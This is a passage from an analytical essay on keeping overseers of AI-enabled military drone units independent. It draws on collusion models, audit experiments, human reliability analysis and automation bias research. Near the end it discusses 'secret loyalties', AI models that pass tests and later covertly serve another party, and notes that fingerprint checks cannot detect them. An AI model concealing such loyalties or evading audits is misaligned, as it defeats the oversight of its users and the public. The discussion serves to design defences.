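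The interrogation cases suggest that professional identity is not always enough to keep military doctors independent. Doctors ought to be unusually hard for a unit to co-opt, because they train for years outside it, they have an ancient code of ethics, and a civilian board can take away their licence. In guidelines published in the early 2000s, Physicians for Human Rights and the University of Cape Town asked military health workers to put their professional identity first. The cases are imperfect evidence about the effect of shared life in a unit, however, because secrecy, orders and fear of another terrorist attack also put pressure on the doctors.

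### Access against distance

An overseer's value depends on what he sees and whether he is willing to act on it. Closeness to the unit tends to help him see more but make him less willing to act. Suppose, for illustration, that an inspector who lives with the drone company sees 80 per cent of serious breaches but reports only 30 per cent of those, or 24 per cent of the total. A visitor who comes once a month might see 25 per cent and report 90 per cent of those, or about 23 per cent of the total. An inspector who lives at brigade headquarters and visits every week might see 50 per cent and report 60 per cent of those, or 30 per cent of the total.

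With different numbers, the resident or the monthly visitor would do better, so the calculation doesn't show that a middle arrangement is always best. It does show why an army can replace a captured overseer with a distant one and be no better off. The calculation also omits what Dickinson's lawyers valued most, which is that a resident inspector can lean over and say "look at that truck again" and prevent a breach if the operator does so.

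Units that use AI may be able to ease the trade-off a little, because their equipment can record what the software displayed and how quickly an operator approved it. A distant inspector with those records would know about the two-second approvals, but not that the captain had been mocking anyone who took longer.

Erosion is hard to tell from cooperation because both reduce open conflict. Suppose the resident inspector objects to 12 of every 100 proposed launches in his first month and 3 of every 100 in his sixth. He may have become more lenient, or the company may have learned what he will refuse and stopped proposing it. The ministry could find out by giving a sample of proposals from both months to reviewers who have never met the company and do not know the dates or the inspector's decisions. If they also object to 12 per 100 from the first month and 3 per 100 from the sixth, the company's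 proposals have improved. If they still object to 12 per 100 from the sixth month, the inspector is letting through about nine per 100 that he should have stopped.

Even that result would not prove that shared life was the cause, because the inspector might be tired, or afraid of the captain's friends at the ministry. The ministry could assign inspectors at random to short and long tours, so that the ones who stay are not just the ones who like the company. If shared life is the cause, erosion should grow with time in the unit, and an inspector who moves to an unfamiliar company should become stricter again. The ministry could also look at how disagreements end. When an inspector and a captain are cooperating, their conversations often change the captain's plan. If the plans stay the same and only the inspector's opinion changes, the inspector is deferring to the captain.

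## What keeps an overseer independent

Economists have a standard model of an overseer who keeps quiet in return for favours, and it shows which parts of his situation an employer can change. The model concerns factories and government departments, so it omits most effects of living under fire. With one extra term, it can also describe an overseer who stays silent without being offered anything.

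### The price of silence

Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) describes a hierarchy with three levels. A principal at the top wants work done, an agent at the bottom does it, and a supervisor in between sees how well the agent is working and reports to the principal. In one of the paper's examples, generals are the principal, a colonel is the supervisor, and his regiment is the agent. In the drone company, the ministry is the principal, the inspector is the supervisor, and the captain and operators are the agent.

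Tirole's main illustration is a workshop. A worker makes parts, and the principal can see that they arrive but not which are faulty. An engineer tests a sample and reports how many were faulty, but he can understate the number. If the principal can see every payment that changes hands, he can easily solve this by paying the engineer a flat wage, so the engineer gains nothing by lying. He then bases the worker's pay on the report.

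The solution fails once the worker can secretly reward the engineer. A flat wage gives the engineer no reason to lie, but also none to refuse the worker's favours. The two do best by reporting few faults and sharing what the worker saves. In this extreme case the principal learns nothing from the report and might as well not employ the engineer. Supervision becomes useful again if the principal later learns something about the quality of the parts and can make the engineer's pay depend on it.

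These rewards are seldom money, because money leaves evidence. Workers can reward a foreman by not striking and by blaming higher management when something goes wrong. Tirole suggests that a regiment can do similar favours for its colonel, and also counts affection and respect as rewards. Nobody needs to propose such a deal aloud. In a long relationship, each side keeps to it because the other can stop helping at any time.

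The agent can also tell more easily than the principal whether the supervisor has kept his side of the deal. If the inspector doesn't report a bad strike, the captain knows at once, but the ministry may never find out. The captain can therefore reward the inspector's silence more reliably than the ministry can reward his honesty.

A simplified version of the inspector's choice fits on one line. He reports a breach if

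W + qP ≥ kG + c

The left side gives the overseer's reasons to report. W is the reward for reporting, such as credit with his own superiors. If he stays silent, q is the chance that someone finds out, and P is the penalty he then suffers. On the right, G is what the unit gains from his silence, and k is the share of that gain it can pass on to him in favours. These terms condense Tirole's argument, although his model is more general.

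The last term, c, was added for this subject and does not come from Tirole. It is the personal burden of reporting a comrade, which the inspector bears even if the company has offered him nothing. For instance, the man he would have to report may once have dragged him out of a burning dugout.

Suppose the operators hit a farmhouse after skipping a required check, and the inspector knows. Reporting it would earn him goodwill worth one month's pay (W = 1). If he stays silent, there is a 20 per cent chance (q = 0.2) that the ministry finds out and ends his career, which would cost him 20 months' pay (P = 20). His silence is worth 40 months of his pay to the company (G = 40), which can pass on a tenth of that in favours (k = 0.1).

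Without c, his reasons to report come to 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5, and his reasons to stay silent come to 0.1 × 40 = 4, so he reports. Now suppose c is 6, meaning that betraying these people would feel as bad as losing six months' pay. His reasons to stay silent rise to 10, and he says nothing. To change his mind, the ministry would have to raise the chance of discovery from 20 to 45 per cent, the penalty from 20 months' pay to 45, or the reward from one month's pay to six. The figures are invented, but they show how rules that would lead a stranger to report can fail when the overseer is a friend.

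Larger rewards and penalties have their own problems. An inspector who earns six months' pay for each breach he reports has a reason to invent some. A harsh penalty for silence also threatens an inspector who honestly missed a breach, so he may protect himself by refusing every doubtful launch. A punishment that comes after the war may not deter an inspector at the front who doubts he will survive it.

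The inspector can also collude by not looking. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to cover an agent who rewards the supervisor for not monitoring at all. In the drone company, the inspector might always take supper during the riskiest launches. He would then have nothing to conceal, so the ministry would have to check his attendance as well as his reports.

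### Patrols and alarms

The captain makes a similar calculation about his own conduct. *Armed servants* (Feaver, 2003) applies this reasoning to whole armed forces, with civilian leaders as the principal and the military as the agent. Whether officers obey depends on whether they expect the civilians to catch and punish misbehaviour. In Feaver's terms, an officer who does what the civilians want is "working", and one who doesn't is "shirking", even if he is busy. The civilians have to decide how intrusively to monitor. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* summarises the theory as predicting that they will tend to monitor less intrusively when monitoring is more burdensome.

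Placing an inspector in the captain's dugout is about as intrusive as monitoring gets, but the inspector deters misconduct only if the captain expects him to report it. Befriending the inspector therefore makes the captain more comfortable and also lowers his risk of being reported.

A principal can routinely send people to look for trouble, or wait for someone to complain. In a 1984 paper on how Congress oversees government agencies, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz called these methods police patrols and fire alarms. Fire alarms take less effort for the principal because the people harmed by an agency's mistakes do most of the watching. This can work well for Congress, since a business treated badly by an agency can usually find a lawyer and a sympathetic representative.

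Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on complaints, is much less dependable in war. A family whose farmhouse was hit behind enemy lines may not know which army did it, let alone which company, and has no safe way to complain. The operators know, but they are at least as attached to each other as the inspector is to them, which discourages them from reporting. A defence ministry that relies on complaints will therefore hear about only a small and unrepresentative part of what goes wrong. It needs more routine inspection than a civilian regulator does, even though inspection is most dangerous and expensive in a war zone. Complaints are still worth collecting, because they can help a small inspectorate decide where to look first.

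Calculations about punishment do not explain all military behaviour. *Principled Agents* (2017) builds on agency theory by adding the culture of the armed services. Culture may matter a good deal for an inspector's independence. An inspector who reports honestly has less to fear from his friends in a service that treats such reports as an ordinary part of the job.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

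The best measurements of what makes overseers more honest come from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, for about a day each time, and reported to the state's pollution board.

*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 plants, run with the board. The researchers chose 233 plants at random for new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, they assigned auditors by lot and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Independent technical staff repeated 20 per cent of these auditors' visits, usually within about a week. In the second year the researchers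 also ranked the auditors by accuracy and paid the best group 52,500 rupees and the worst 35,000. This rewarded accuracy, so an auditor gained nothing by inventing violations.

*Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, J-PAL's summary of its own study, states that 29 per cent of audit reports under the old rules falsely showed a plant within the limit. For particulates, the auditors reported 7 per cent of plants over the limit, while independent checks found 59 per cent. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

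The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time were more honest under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

Gujarat's old system barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row. This rotation did not keep the auditors honest, probably because the next plant would also want a clean report. Rotating overseers between military units does little if every unit they might move to has the same power over them.

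The researchers also tested more frequent government inspections on a larger group of plants, raising the average from 1.39 to 3.14 visits a year. Citations for violations more than doubled, from 0.15 to 0.35 per plant, but expensive penalties such as cutting off a plant's electricity hardly changed. In a preliminary analysis, pollution did not fall significantly. In the condition above, the visits raised q but hardly changed P. A defence ministry that doubled its visits to drone companies without punishing anyone might see similarly little improvement.

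The experiment has two limits as evidence about military overseers. First, Duflo and colleagues tested the new audit rules as a package, so their results cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or repeat checks. Second, the old system failed mainly because auditors needed the plants' business. Duflo and colleagues recognised that their reform could fail if auditors were too loyal to the firms. It succeeded, but these auditors visited for a day at a time and did not owe their lives to the people they audited, so c was probably small.

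Repeat checks are also harder in war because a strike happens once, while a smoking chimney is usually still smoking a week later. A second inspector would have to work from video, launch logs and, if anyone can reach it, the site of the strike. The company could lose the logs if it keeps the only copy.

### Attachment without a bribe

Financial auditors offer better evidence about c, because many return to the same client's offices year after year. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* argues that failed audits rarely come from deliberate collusion, and that the relationship with the client makes objectivity psychologically impossible even for honest auditors. "Impossible" is too strong, because researchers have measured a tendency that varies between auditors.

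In *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity*, Bamber and Iyer (2007) asked practising auditors how closely they identified with a client and whether they would accept its position in an accounting dispute. Auditors who identified more with the client were more willing to accept its position. Those who identified strongly with their profession were less willing, which suggests that an inspectorate could protect its inspectors' independence by giving them a strong professional identity.

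Later research casts some doubt on whether professional identity offers that protection. Öhman and Svanberg (2015), in *Påverkar en identifiering med klienterna revisorers oberoende?*, also found that auditors who identified with clients were more likely to accept their accounts and to cut corners in the audit. But identifying with the profession's values did not seem to prevent this. Bauer's *The Effects of Situated Client Identity and Professional Identity Salience* suggests this may be because a professional identity helps only when it is at the front of the auditor's mind. It may not be for an inspector who has not spoken to another inspector in two months.

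Neidermeyer and co-authors (2017) surveyed 198 auditors in Sweden and found that those who saw a client's leaders as inspiring were less objective. Identification with the client explained only part of the effect, so an inspector might go easy on a captain he admires even if he feels no particular tie to the company.

Caring about a unit does not always harm an overseer's objectivity. In *Client identification and client commitment in a privately held client setting*, Herda and Lavelle distinguish identification, a feeling of oneness with the client, from commitment to the client, and find that they have opposite effects on objectivity. The same is plausible for soldiers. An inspector who is committed to the company but doesn't feel part of it may think the kindest thing he can do is report a bad habit before it kills someone.

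Surveys like these can't establish that identifying with a client makes an auditor give way, because an auditor who has given way may come to identify with the client afterwards. They also can't provide an estimate of c in a unit under fire. But they suggest that attachment can bias an overseer even in an ordinary office, where the client has only been pleasant to him.

Each American nuclear power station has at least two inspectors who work there full time and have offices at the plant, according to *Resident Inspector*, a glossary entry from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC limits how long they may stay, and in September 2025 it approved raising the limit from seven years to ten because it was still struggling to fill the posts (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). Hanson (2025), one of the commissioners, noted that the old limit forced inspectors to move at least every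 seven years.

The commission has worried about the effects of turnover for decades. A staff paper, NRC (1997), reported that resident inspectors had less experience on average than in the past and that more of them had left the programme in each of the previous four years. In 2025 the commission asked its staff to assess later how the longer tours and related changes had affected recruitment and retention, but did not ask whether inspectors grow more lenient between their seventh and tenth years. The NRC's record is therefore good evidence that rotation has substantial drawbacks, but it provides very little evidence of how much rotation increases independence.

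The NRC also has a much less demanding measure. Its inspection manual, NRC (2026), requires resident inspectors to spend at least a week each year inspecting another site "to enhance objectivity". This would probably transfer to a drone company better than the tour limit would, since a week with another company could help an inspector notice lapses he has been overlooking in his own. The seven-year tour limit is longer than most wars, and nuclear inspectors go home in the evening, so it offers no guide to how many months an inspector can live alongside soldiers before he loses his objectivity.

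### What the remedies would cost a unit at war

Random assignment is the simplest remedy. The inspectorate draws a name from its list of qualified people, so the captain cannot ask for a friend. This works only if the list is long enough. In a small new branch such as drone warfare, the people who understand the equipment may all know each other already, and a longer list would include inspectors who do not understand the equipment. Random assignment also does not prevent friendships that form after the inspector arrives.

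If inspectors have a separate career, in which only the inspectorate appraises and promotes them, the captain can no longer offer them some of his most valuable favours, and k falls. American law protects military lawyers' advice but does little to protect their next posting, so a separate career goes further. But officers who spend their whole careers inspecting will know less about fighting, and a small corps with few senior posts may struggle to attract good people.

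A separate career also makes the inspector more dependent on the inspectorate's leaders. If they want to spare the ministry embarrassment, an honest report will damage his prospects, and W becomes negative. Tirole notes that a supervisor can side with the principal against the agent, and gives a conscript army as an example. An inspector who sides with the ministry might blame a conscript operator for a strike that resulted from the ministry's orders.

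Rotation weakens the unspoken deals that depend on a long relationship. Tirole gives this as one reason France has corps of civil servants who move between organisations. Each change of inspector also checks the previous inspector's work, since the newcomer has no reason to hide what his predecessor ignored. But a new inspector may need weeks to learn what a normal launch looks like, and until then he depends on the company to tell him. A long handover shortens this period, but it also gives the old inspector time to teach the new one what to overlook. The NRC's manual allows about three months for the handover, which would be half of a six-month tour.

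Repeat checks in Gujarat cost about $180 per plant per year. For a military unit, the cost depends on how often it fires. If a drone company makes 50 launches a day and a reviewer needs half an hour per recording, checking 20 per cent of the launches would take five hours a day. The army would then need roughly one reviewer for every company. The reviewers could at least work far from the front and never meet the people they were checking.

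A ministry might prefer to check fewer launches and punish silence more severely. In theory, this can keep the expected penalty, qP, the same for less money. Duflo and colleagues warn against taking this too far, because fewer checks make bribing the checkers easier and more worthwhile.

Protected reporting is meant to reduce the harm an inspector suffers for reporting on his own unit. A ministry can ban reprisals and keep the source of a report secret, but in a company of 30 people with one inspector, everyone will guess who it was. Automatic reporting may work better. If a rule requires the inspector to send the full launch log to the ministry every night, he can truthfully tell his friends that he had no choice. In Tirole's model, organisations rely on such impersonal rules because they leave less room for a supervisor to collude. However, the ministry would receive many trivial reports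 and lose the judgement of the one person who knew which of them mattered.

Posting the inspector outside the unit reduces c by making him less of a comrade, but he also sees less. Tirole makes the same point about consulting firms, which have few ties to the organisations they study but often get limited access to information. How much of a problem this is also depends on the inspector's job. From brigade headquarters he can review yesterday's launches fairly easily. But if the company needs his agreement before each launch and the radio link is jammed, the captain has to choose between waiting for him and going ahead without him.

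## How much safety a second check adds

An inspector whose career does not depend on the captain can still make the same mistake as the captain's operator. If the targeting software labels an ambulance as a supply truck and both people rely on that label, both will miss the error. The safety added by the inspector's check depends on how often he misses errors and on whether he misses the same ones as the operator.

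Suppose the operator fails to spot 5 per cent of the targets that the company ought not to attack, and the inspector, working alone, would also miss 5 per cent. Multiplying the two rates gives the share that both will miss, 0.25 per cent or 25 in 10,000, only if their mistakes are independent, meaning that the inspector is no more likely to miss a target when the operator has missed it. If the inspector always misses what the operator misses, together they let through 500 in 10,000, as many as the operator would alone.

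### Five levels of dependence

Engineers who study accidents at nuclear power stations have formulas for the cases in between. In human reliability analysis, their field, *dependence* is the degree to which a second checker tends to make the same error as the first. One of the most widely used methods, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), whose handbook dates from 1983, divides dependence into five levels. In the table, p is the second checker's miss rate if his errors are independent of the first checker's. Each formula gives his chance of missing a bad target that the first checker has missed. Multiplying the result by the first checker's own miss rate, here also 5 per cent, gives the chance that both miss it.

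| Dependence | Second checker's chance of missing what the first missed | At p = 0.05 | Both miss | Bad targets let through per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 5% | 0.25% | 25 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 9.75% | 0.49% | 49 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 18.6% | 0.93% | 93 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 52.5% | 2.63% | 263 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 5% | 500 |

Even low dependence nearly doubles the number of bad targets that get through, compared with independent checks. At high dependence, the second checker catches only about half of the bad targets that the first lets through.

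All five formulas have the form d + (1 − d)p, where d is the degree of dependence and equals 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. This can be read as the second checker repeating the first one's error in a fraction d of cases and making a fresh judgment in the rest. Suppose the ministry trains the inspector until he misses only 1 per cent of bad targets by himself. If his errors are independent of the operator's, the pair's joint miss rate falls by four fifths. At high dependence (d = 1/2), he still misses 50.5 per cent of what the operator missed, down from 52.5 per cent. The training then achieves almost nothing, and the ministry would do better to give him different evidence from the operator's.

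The values of d are also much less well supported than the formulas suggest. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that these values never had a documented basis. The handbook itself recommended revising them, but analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park made preliminary estimates from students who operated a simulated reactor. Across eight pairs of actions, d ranged from about 20 to 100 per cent, always above THERP's moderate level. It was 100 per cent for the two pairs that students performed in the same area of the screen, and 20 to 53 per cent for the six in different areas.

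These estimates rest on one or two double failures for each pair of actions. Every listed pair had at least one, which probably pushes the estimates up. The same student also performed both actions. The estimates are therefore a poor guide to the dependence between an operator and an inspector, but they are a reason not to assume that this dependence is low.

### One screen, one model and two people

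In an AI-enabled unit, the most obvious source of dependence is a shared screen. If the video feed has frozen or the map is out of date, both checkers rely on the same wrong information. Posting the inspector to brigade headquarters does not solve this if headquarters receives the same feed.

Giving the inspector his own software may not make his check independent. If it runs on the same model as the operator's, it will usually make the same errors, and even different models may share errors if they were trained on similar images. The inspector can also count the same evidence twice, by treating the software's recommendation and the operator's approval as two opinions when the operator may only have been agreeing with the software.

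*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models this problem for one person and one AI system. The value of the AI's help depends on its accuracy, on how much its evidence overlaps with the person's, and on how the person combines the two. In the paper's data, AI help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, even though people gave it only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, was more capable than a small Llama model and overlapped less with what people already knew. It was so much more accurate than the people that the best results would have come from using its answers alone. A second opinion is therefore more valuable when it overlaps less with the first, but people can lose that value by ignoring it.

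Dependence can also arise because each checker expects the other to catch the error. Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, describes two pilots who were supposed to independently confirm the identity of some helicopters. The second pilot could not get a clear view and said only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot then assumed that the other had identified them correctly.

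A rule that requires two checks may not produce two independent judgments. Suppose a hospital requires two nurses to calculate a dose before a patient receives it. If the first nurse tells the second her answer, the second may simply agree.

### Sagan's warning about extra guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) gave three reasons why adding guards could make the facilities less secure.

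Each extra component can introduce a fault that defeats all the others. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* illustrates this with aircraft engines. More engines make it less likely that all of them will stop, but more likely that one will catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Among guards, the equivalent is an insider who works for the attackers. An inspector with access to a drone company's launch system likewise gives the enemy one more person to bribe and one more password to steal.

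Sagan's next reason is shirking, in which people make less effort because they expect someone else to do the job. He illustrated it with a guard who has a 75 per cent chance of stopping an attack when alone, and assumed that each additional guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. If one successful guard is enough to stop the attack, two guards at 60 per cent each have an 84 per cent chance of stopping it. Three guards do slightly worse than two, five do worse than one, and six have no chance of stopping it.

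The last reason is overcompensation, where people take more risks because they feel safer. A captain who trusts the inspector to catch bad targets may propose more doubtful ones. At high dependence, the second check roughly halves the share of bad targets that get through. If the company then proposes 1.9 times as many bad targets, the benefit disappears.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that nobody knew how strong these effects were, and that small changes in the assumptions gave very different results. If each extra guard multiplies his colleagues' effectiveness by 0.85, instead of subtracting 15 points from it, the group's chance of success peaks at about 92 per cent with five guards and never collapses. Extra guards can also help against insiders, because a very small force may not have enough people for a two-person rule like the one for nuclear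 weapons. In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, insiders could make a security system backfire, and shirking made this worse. But he built the simulation largely on Sagan's hypotheses, so it is not independent evidence for them.

The shirking argument is weaker against adding a second checker than it first appears, and Sagan's numbers support it better against adding a fifth. Going from one guard to two improves security in both Sagan's version and Bunn's, though two guards fall short of the 94 per cent they would achieve if neither slackened.

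The designer Don Norman describes another danger in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). If a safety rule gets in the way of the work, the most dedicated workers will defeat it, for example by propping open a locked door. In a drone company, an honest, hard-working inspector who wants the company to succeed might leave his password with the captain when he goes to sleep.

### Experiments on automation bias

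Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine does not flag. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that it can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. It also makes the two checks less independent, since both people will tend to repeat the machine's errors if they rely on it.

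The most relevant experiments date from the late 1990s. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka first had 80 students each fly a simulated aircraft while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computerised aid that told them when something needed a response. The aid failed to report six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew that the gauges and map were always right.

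The students thought the aid was less reliable than it was, so blind faith in it does not explain this. The aid raised their overall accuracy from about 84 to 89 per cent. Taking the software away from a drone company might therefore cause more mistakes than it prevented.

Skitka then tested whether a second person helped, comparing 48 pairs with 48 people working alone. In each pair, a pilot flew and pressed the buttons, while a co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring and also did multiplication problems. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to flag, and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Working in pairs made no significant difference to either number. If two people had each missed an average of 1.85 events independently, both would have missed only about 0.57 of the six.

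Warning people about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed, from 3.84 with ordinary training to 2.59. Neither telling them they must verify the aid's instructions nor displaying the word "Verify" had a significant effect. None of these measures reduced the number of events they missed. A journal version, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000), reports the same pattern.

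This experiment gives good reason not to multiply two checkers' miss rates to estimate how often both will fail, but it does not prove that a second checker is useless. The co-pilots were students who also had arithmetic to do, and only the pilot could act. The sample of 48 pairs may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit. An inspector with no other task and the power to stop a launch might do better.

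In another of her experiments, Skitka told 70 students that a computer and the engine gauges disagreed about which engine to shut down, and told them how reliable each source was. The students mostly followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the earlier experiments had probably failed to look at the gauges, rather than looked and disbelieved them. An inspector may therefore do better if his display shows the raw video beside the software's label, with the error rate of each.

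More recently, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) individually tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on whether they could identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Each person did ten rounds and had seven or ten seconds to look at each aircraft. In most rounds, after giving a first answer, they received advice that might be right or wrong and could then keep or change their answer. They were told the advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst.

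People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, those with the least background in AI switched about 20 per cent of the time, those with a moderate background 25 per cent, and those with the most 16 per cent. Inspectors who know a little about AI may therefore defer to it more than those who know nothing, although Horowitz and Kahn did not assign people's background at random. Switching was sensible when the advice was right, so these figures are not error rates. People switched more in the harder rounds, which matters because a unit most needs a second opinion when the situation is unclear.

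Research from 2025 and 2026 on how people check AI is more mixed. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) had 2,784 participants extract greenhouse gas figures from company reports with the help of suggestions. Their attitudes to AI predicted their success better than demographic factors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort or when they thought well of AI. An inspector who can approve a launch with one click but must fill in a long form to refuse it is in a similar position.

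Experts doing familiar work seem less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. All four that did not find it tested experts on realistic work, and the other studies that did so found much weaker evidence of bias. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which concerns court rulings against people who have not responded to a claim, reviewers followed some of the AI's wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they were more accurate with the AI than without it.

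This is encouraging for a trained inspector, though court reviewers do not work under fire. No published experiment appears to have had two human checkers share a current AI system, so the best evidence on pairs still comes from studies of students in the 1990s.

A force could measure dependence for itself by planting targets that it knows to be bad. Yang and Park's formula can be written as

d = (r − p)/(1 − p)

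where r is the share of the first checker's misses that the second also misses. Suppose the inspectorate plants 400 bad targets in simulated missions. The operator misses 20 of them, and the inspector misses 12 of those 20, so r is 0.6. If p is 0.05, d comes to about 58 per cent, slightly worse than THERP's high level. The result is rough because it depends on only 20 cases, and if the inspector had missed nine of them, d would be 42 per cent. But it would tell the ministry far more than a rule stating that two people must check.

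### How many good launches a second veto stops

An inspector who can refuse a launch will sometimes refuse one that should have gone ahead. Suppose the drone company proposes 1,000 launches, of which 20 are bad and 980 are sound. The operator and the inspector each miss 5 per cent of the bad ones and wrongly refuse 5 per cent of the sound ones. Either can stop a launch, and we assume for now that their errors are independent.

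| | Bad launches that go ahead | Sound launches refused |
|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 1 | 49 |
| Operator and inspector | 0.05 | 96 |

The inspector prevents 0.95 of a bad launch and stops about 47 additional sound ones, or roughly 49 wrongful refusals for each bad launch prevented. Whether that is acceptable depends on the targets. If a refusal only delays an attack on an empty depot by a day, 49 refusals may be justified to spare a family. If the targets are rocket launchers about to fire on a town, the refusals could lead to more deaths than they prevent. Nuclear forces face the same problem in the "always" half of always/never.

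Dependence between the checkers does not improve this trade-off. If they are highly dependent in both kinds of error, the inspector prevents only about half as many bad launches but also adds only about half as many wrongful refusals, so he still stops about 49 sound launches for each bad one he prevents. This ratio depends much more on the quality of the proposals. If 200 of the 1,000 were bad, he would stop only four sound launches for each bad one he prevented. A second veto is therefore most worthwhile for a unit, or a type of target, with a record of bad proposals.

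Sending disagreements to a third reviewer would reduce wrongful refusals. If this reviewer also errs 5 per cent of the time, independently of the other two, only about seven sound launches in the example are refused instead of 96. The number of bad launches that go ahead rises from 0.05 to about 0.15, still well below the one that the operator alone would approve. The third reviewer would have to settle about 95 disputes per 1,000 proposals, and would add much less if he were looking at the same screen as the others. The inspector would also lose his veto, because the operator and the third reviewer could outvote him. It would therefore matter a great deal who appointed the third reviewer, since a captain who had the operator's support would need only one more ally to get his way.

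## Where a second authority could act on an AI-enabled weapon

Soldiers are an informal check on their commanders. A general who wants to seize a parliament needs drivers, pilots and riflemen, any of whom may refuse to go. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that autonomous weapons could remove this check. A head of state who had replaced soldiers with machines that obeyed only him could stage a coup without persuading anyone. The argument concerns AI well beyond today's, but it applies even if only part of the army is automated. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

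The most recent prominent case of refusal comes from South Korea. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and troops went to the National Assembly. Within hours, enough members had got into the building to vote to end it. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says the commanders who refused orders during the crisis probably prevented something worse. But some soldiers did break into the parliament through its windows.

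Soldiers often obey unlawful orders. Forethought itself notes more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and most of them needed armed people to go along. That number is not a rate of obedience, because it leaves out every plot that failed because an officer refused. Still, relying on soldiers to refuse unlawful orders has failed many times.

Even rare refusals can matter. Suppose one soldier in 100 would refuse to fire on a crowd. If soldiers decide independently, a company of 100 has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one who refuses. If a single operator controls 100 drones instead, the chance of a refusal is 1 per cent. One refusal doesn't stop the other 99 soldiers from firing, and soldiers copy those who fire as well as those who refuse. But a coup plotter cannot tell beforehand who will refuse or who will call a journalist. Forethought thinks established democracies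 see few attempted coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Obedient drones would give a plotter much less reason to fear refusal or exposure.

A second authority could restore some of that uncertainty. It would have to act at control points, the steps in the life of a weapon or mission where someone can permit, limit, stop or examine what the system does.

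### Accepting a system and changing it

A force first decides whether to accept a weapon or targeting tool. To review that decision, the overseer needs to know how often the software mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones, in what conditions, and how its makers have traded that error against missing real targets. Michael Santoro, a management professor, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that this trade-off is a design choice, and that operators under time pressure cannot make it consistently. His example is a reported threat linked only to a white van. A system set to catch more dangerous vans will also flag more harmless ones. That setting may affect more people than any other decision, and an overseer brought in after it is fixed has missed the chance to review it beforehand.

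The overseer also needs to know whether the system serves anyone besides its official users. Forethought warns of secret loyalties, in which an AI system behaves normally in tests but later secretly serves someone else. It wants independent auditors to examine the model's internals, training data and training code, including the code's change history. According to Forethought, the deceptions that developers could train into a model in 2025 were basic and easy to discover, but developers may get better at hiding loyalties faster than auditors get better at finding them. Buying from several suppliers limits the damage, unless they all used the same company's AI to design their products.

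Once the overseer has accepted a model, a digital fingerprint can be used to confirm that the unit is running it. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that a hash function computes from the model's file, and any change to the file produces a completely different string. Forethought recommends taking a model's fingerprint straight after training and keeping copies in several safe places. The overseer would hold one copy, and the weapon's loading equipment would check the model against it before each mission. A match proves that the unit is flying the model that passed the tests, but the check can't detect a hidden loyalty that the tests missed, because the fingerprint would still match.

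Digital signatures are the usual way to control later software updates. The signer uses a private key to produce a code from the update's digital fingerprint, and the weapon checks that code with the matching public key. Without the private key, nobody can produce a valid code for altered software. If the weapon requires two signatures, one from the army's software office and one from the inspectorate, neither office can change the software alone.

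Before signing, the inspectorate needs to know what has changed and whether anyone has repeated the tests. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that a weapon whose behaviour changes after its legal review is no longer the weapon the lawyers reviewed, so the duty to review it should apply again. Their design repeatedly checks the model's state and makes unauthorised learning in the field grounds for withdrawing the weapon's authority to act.

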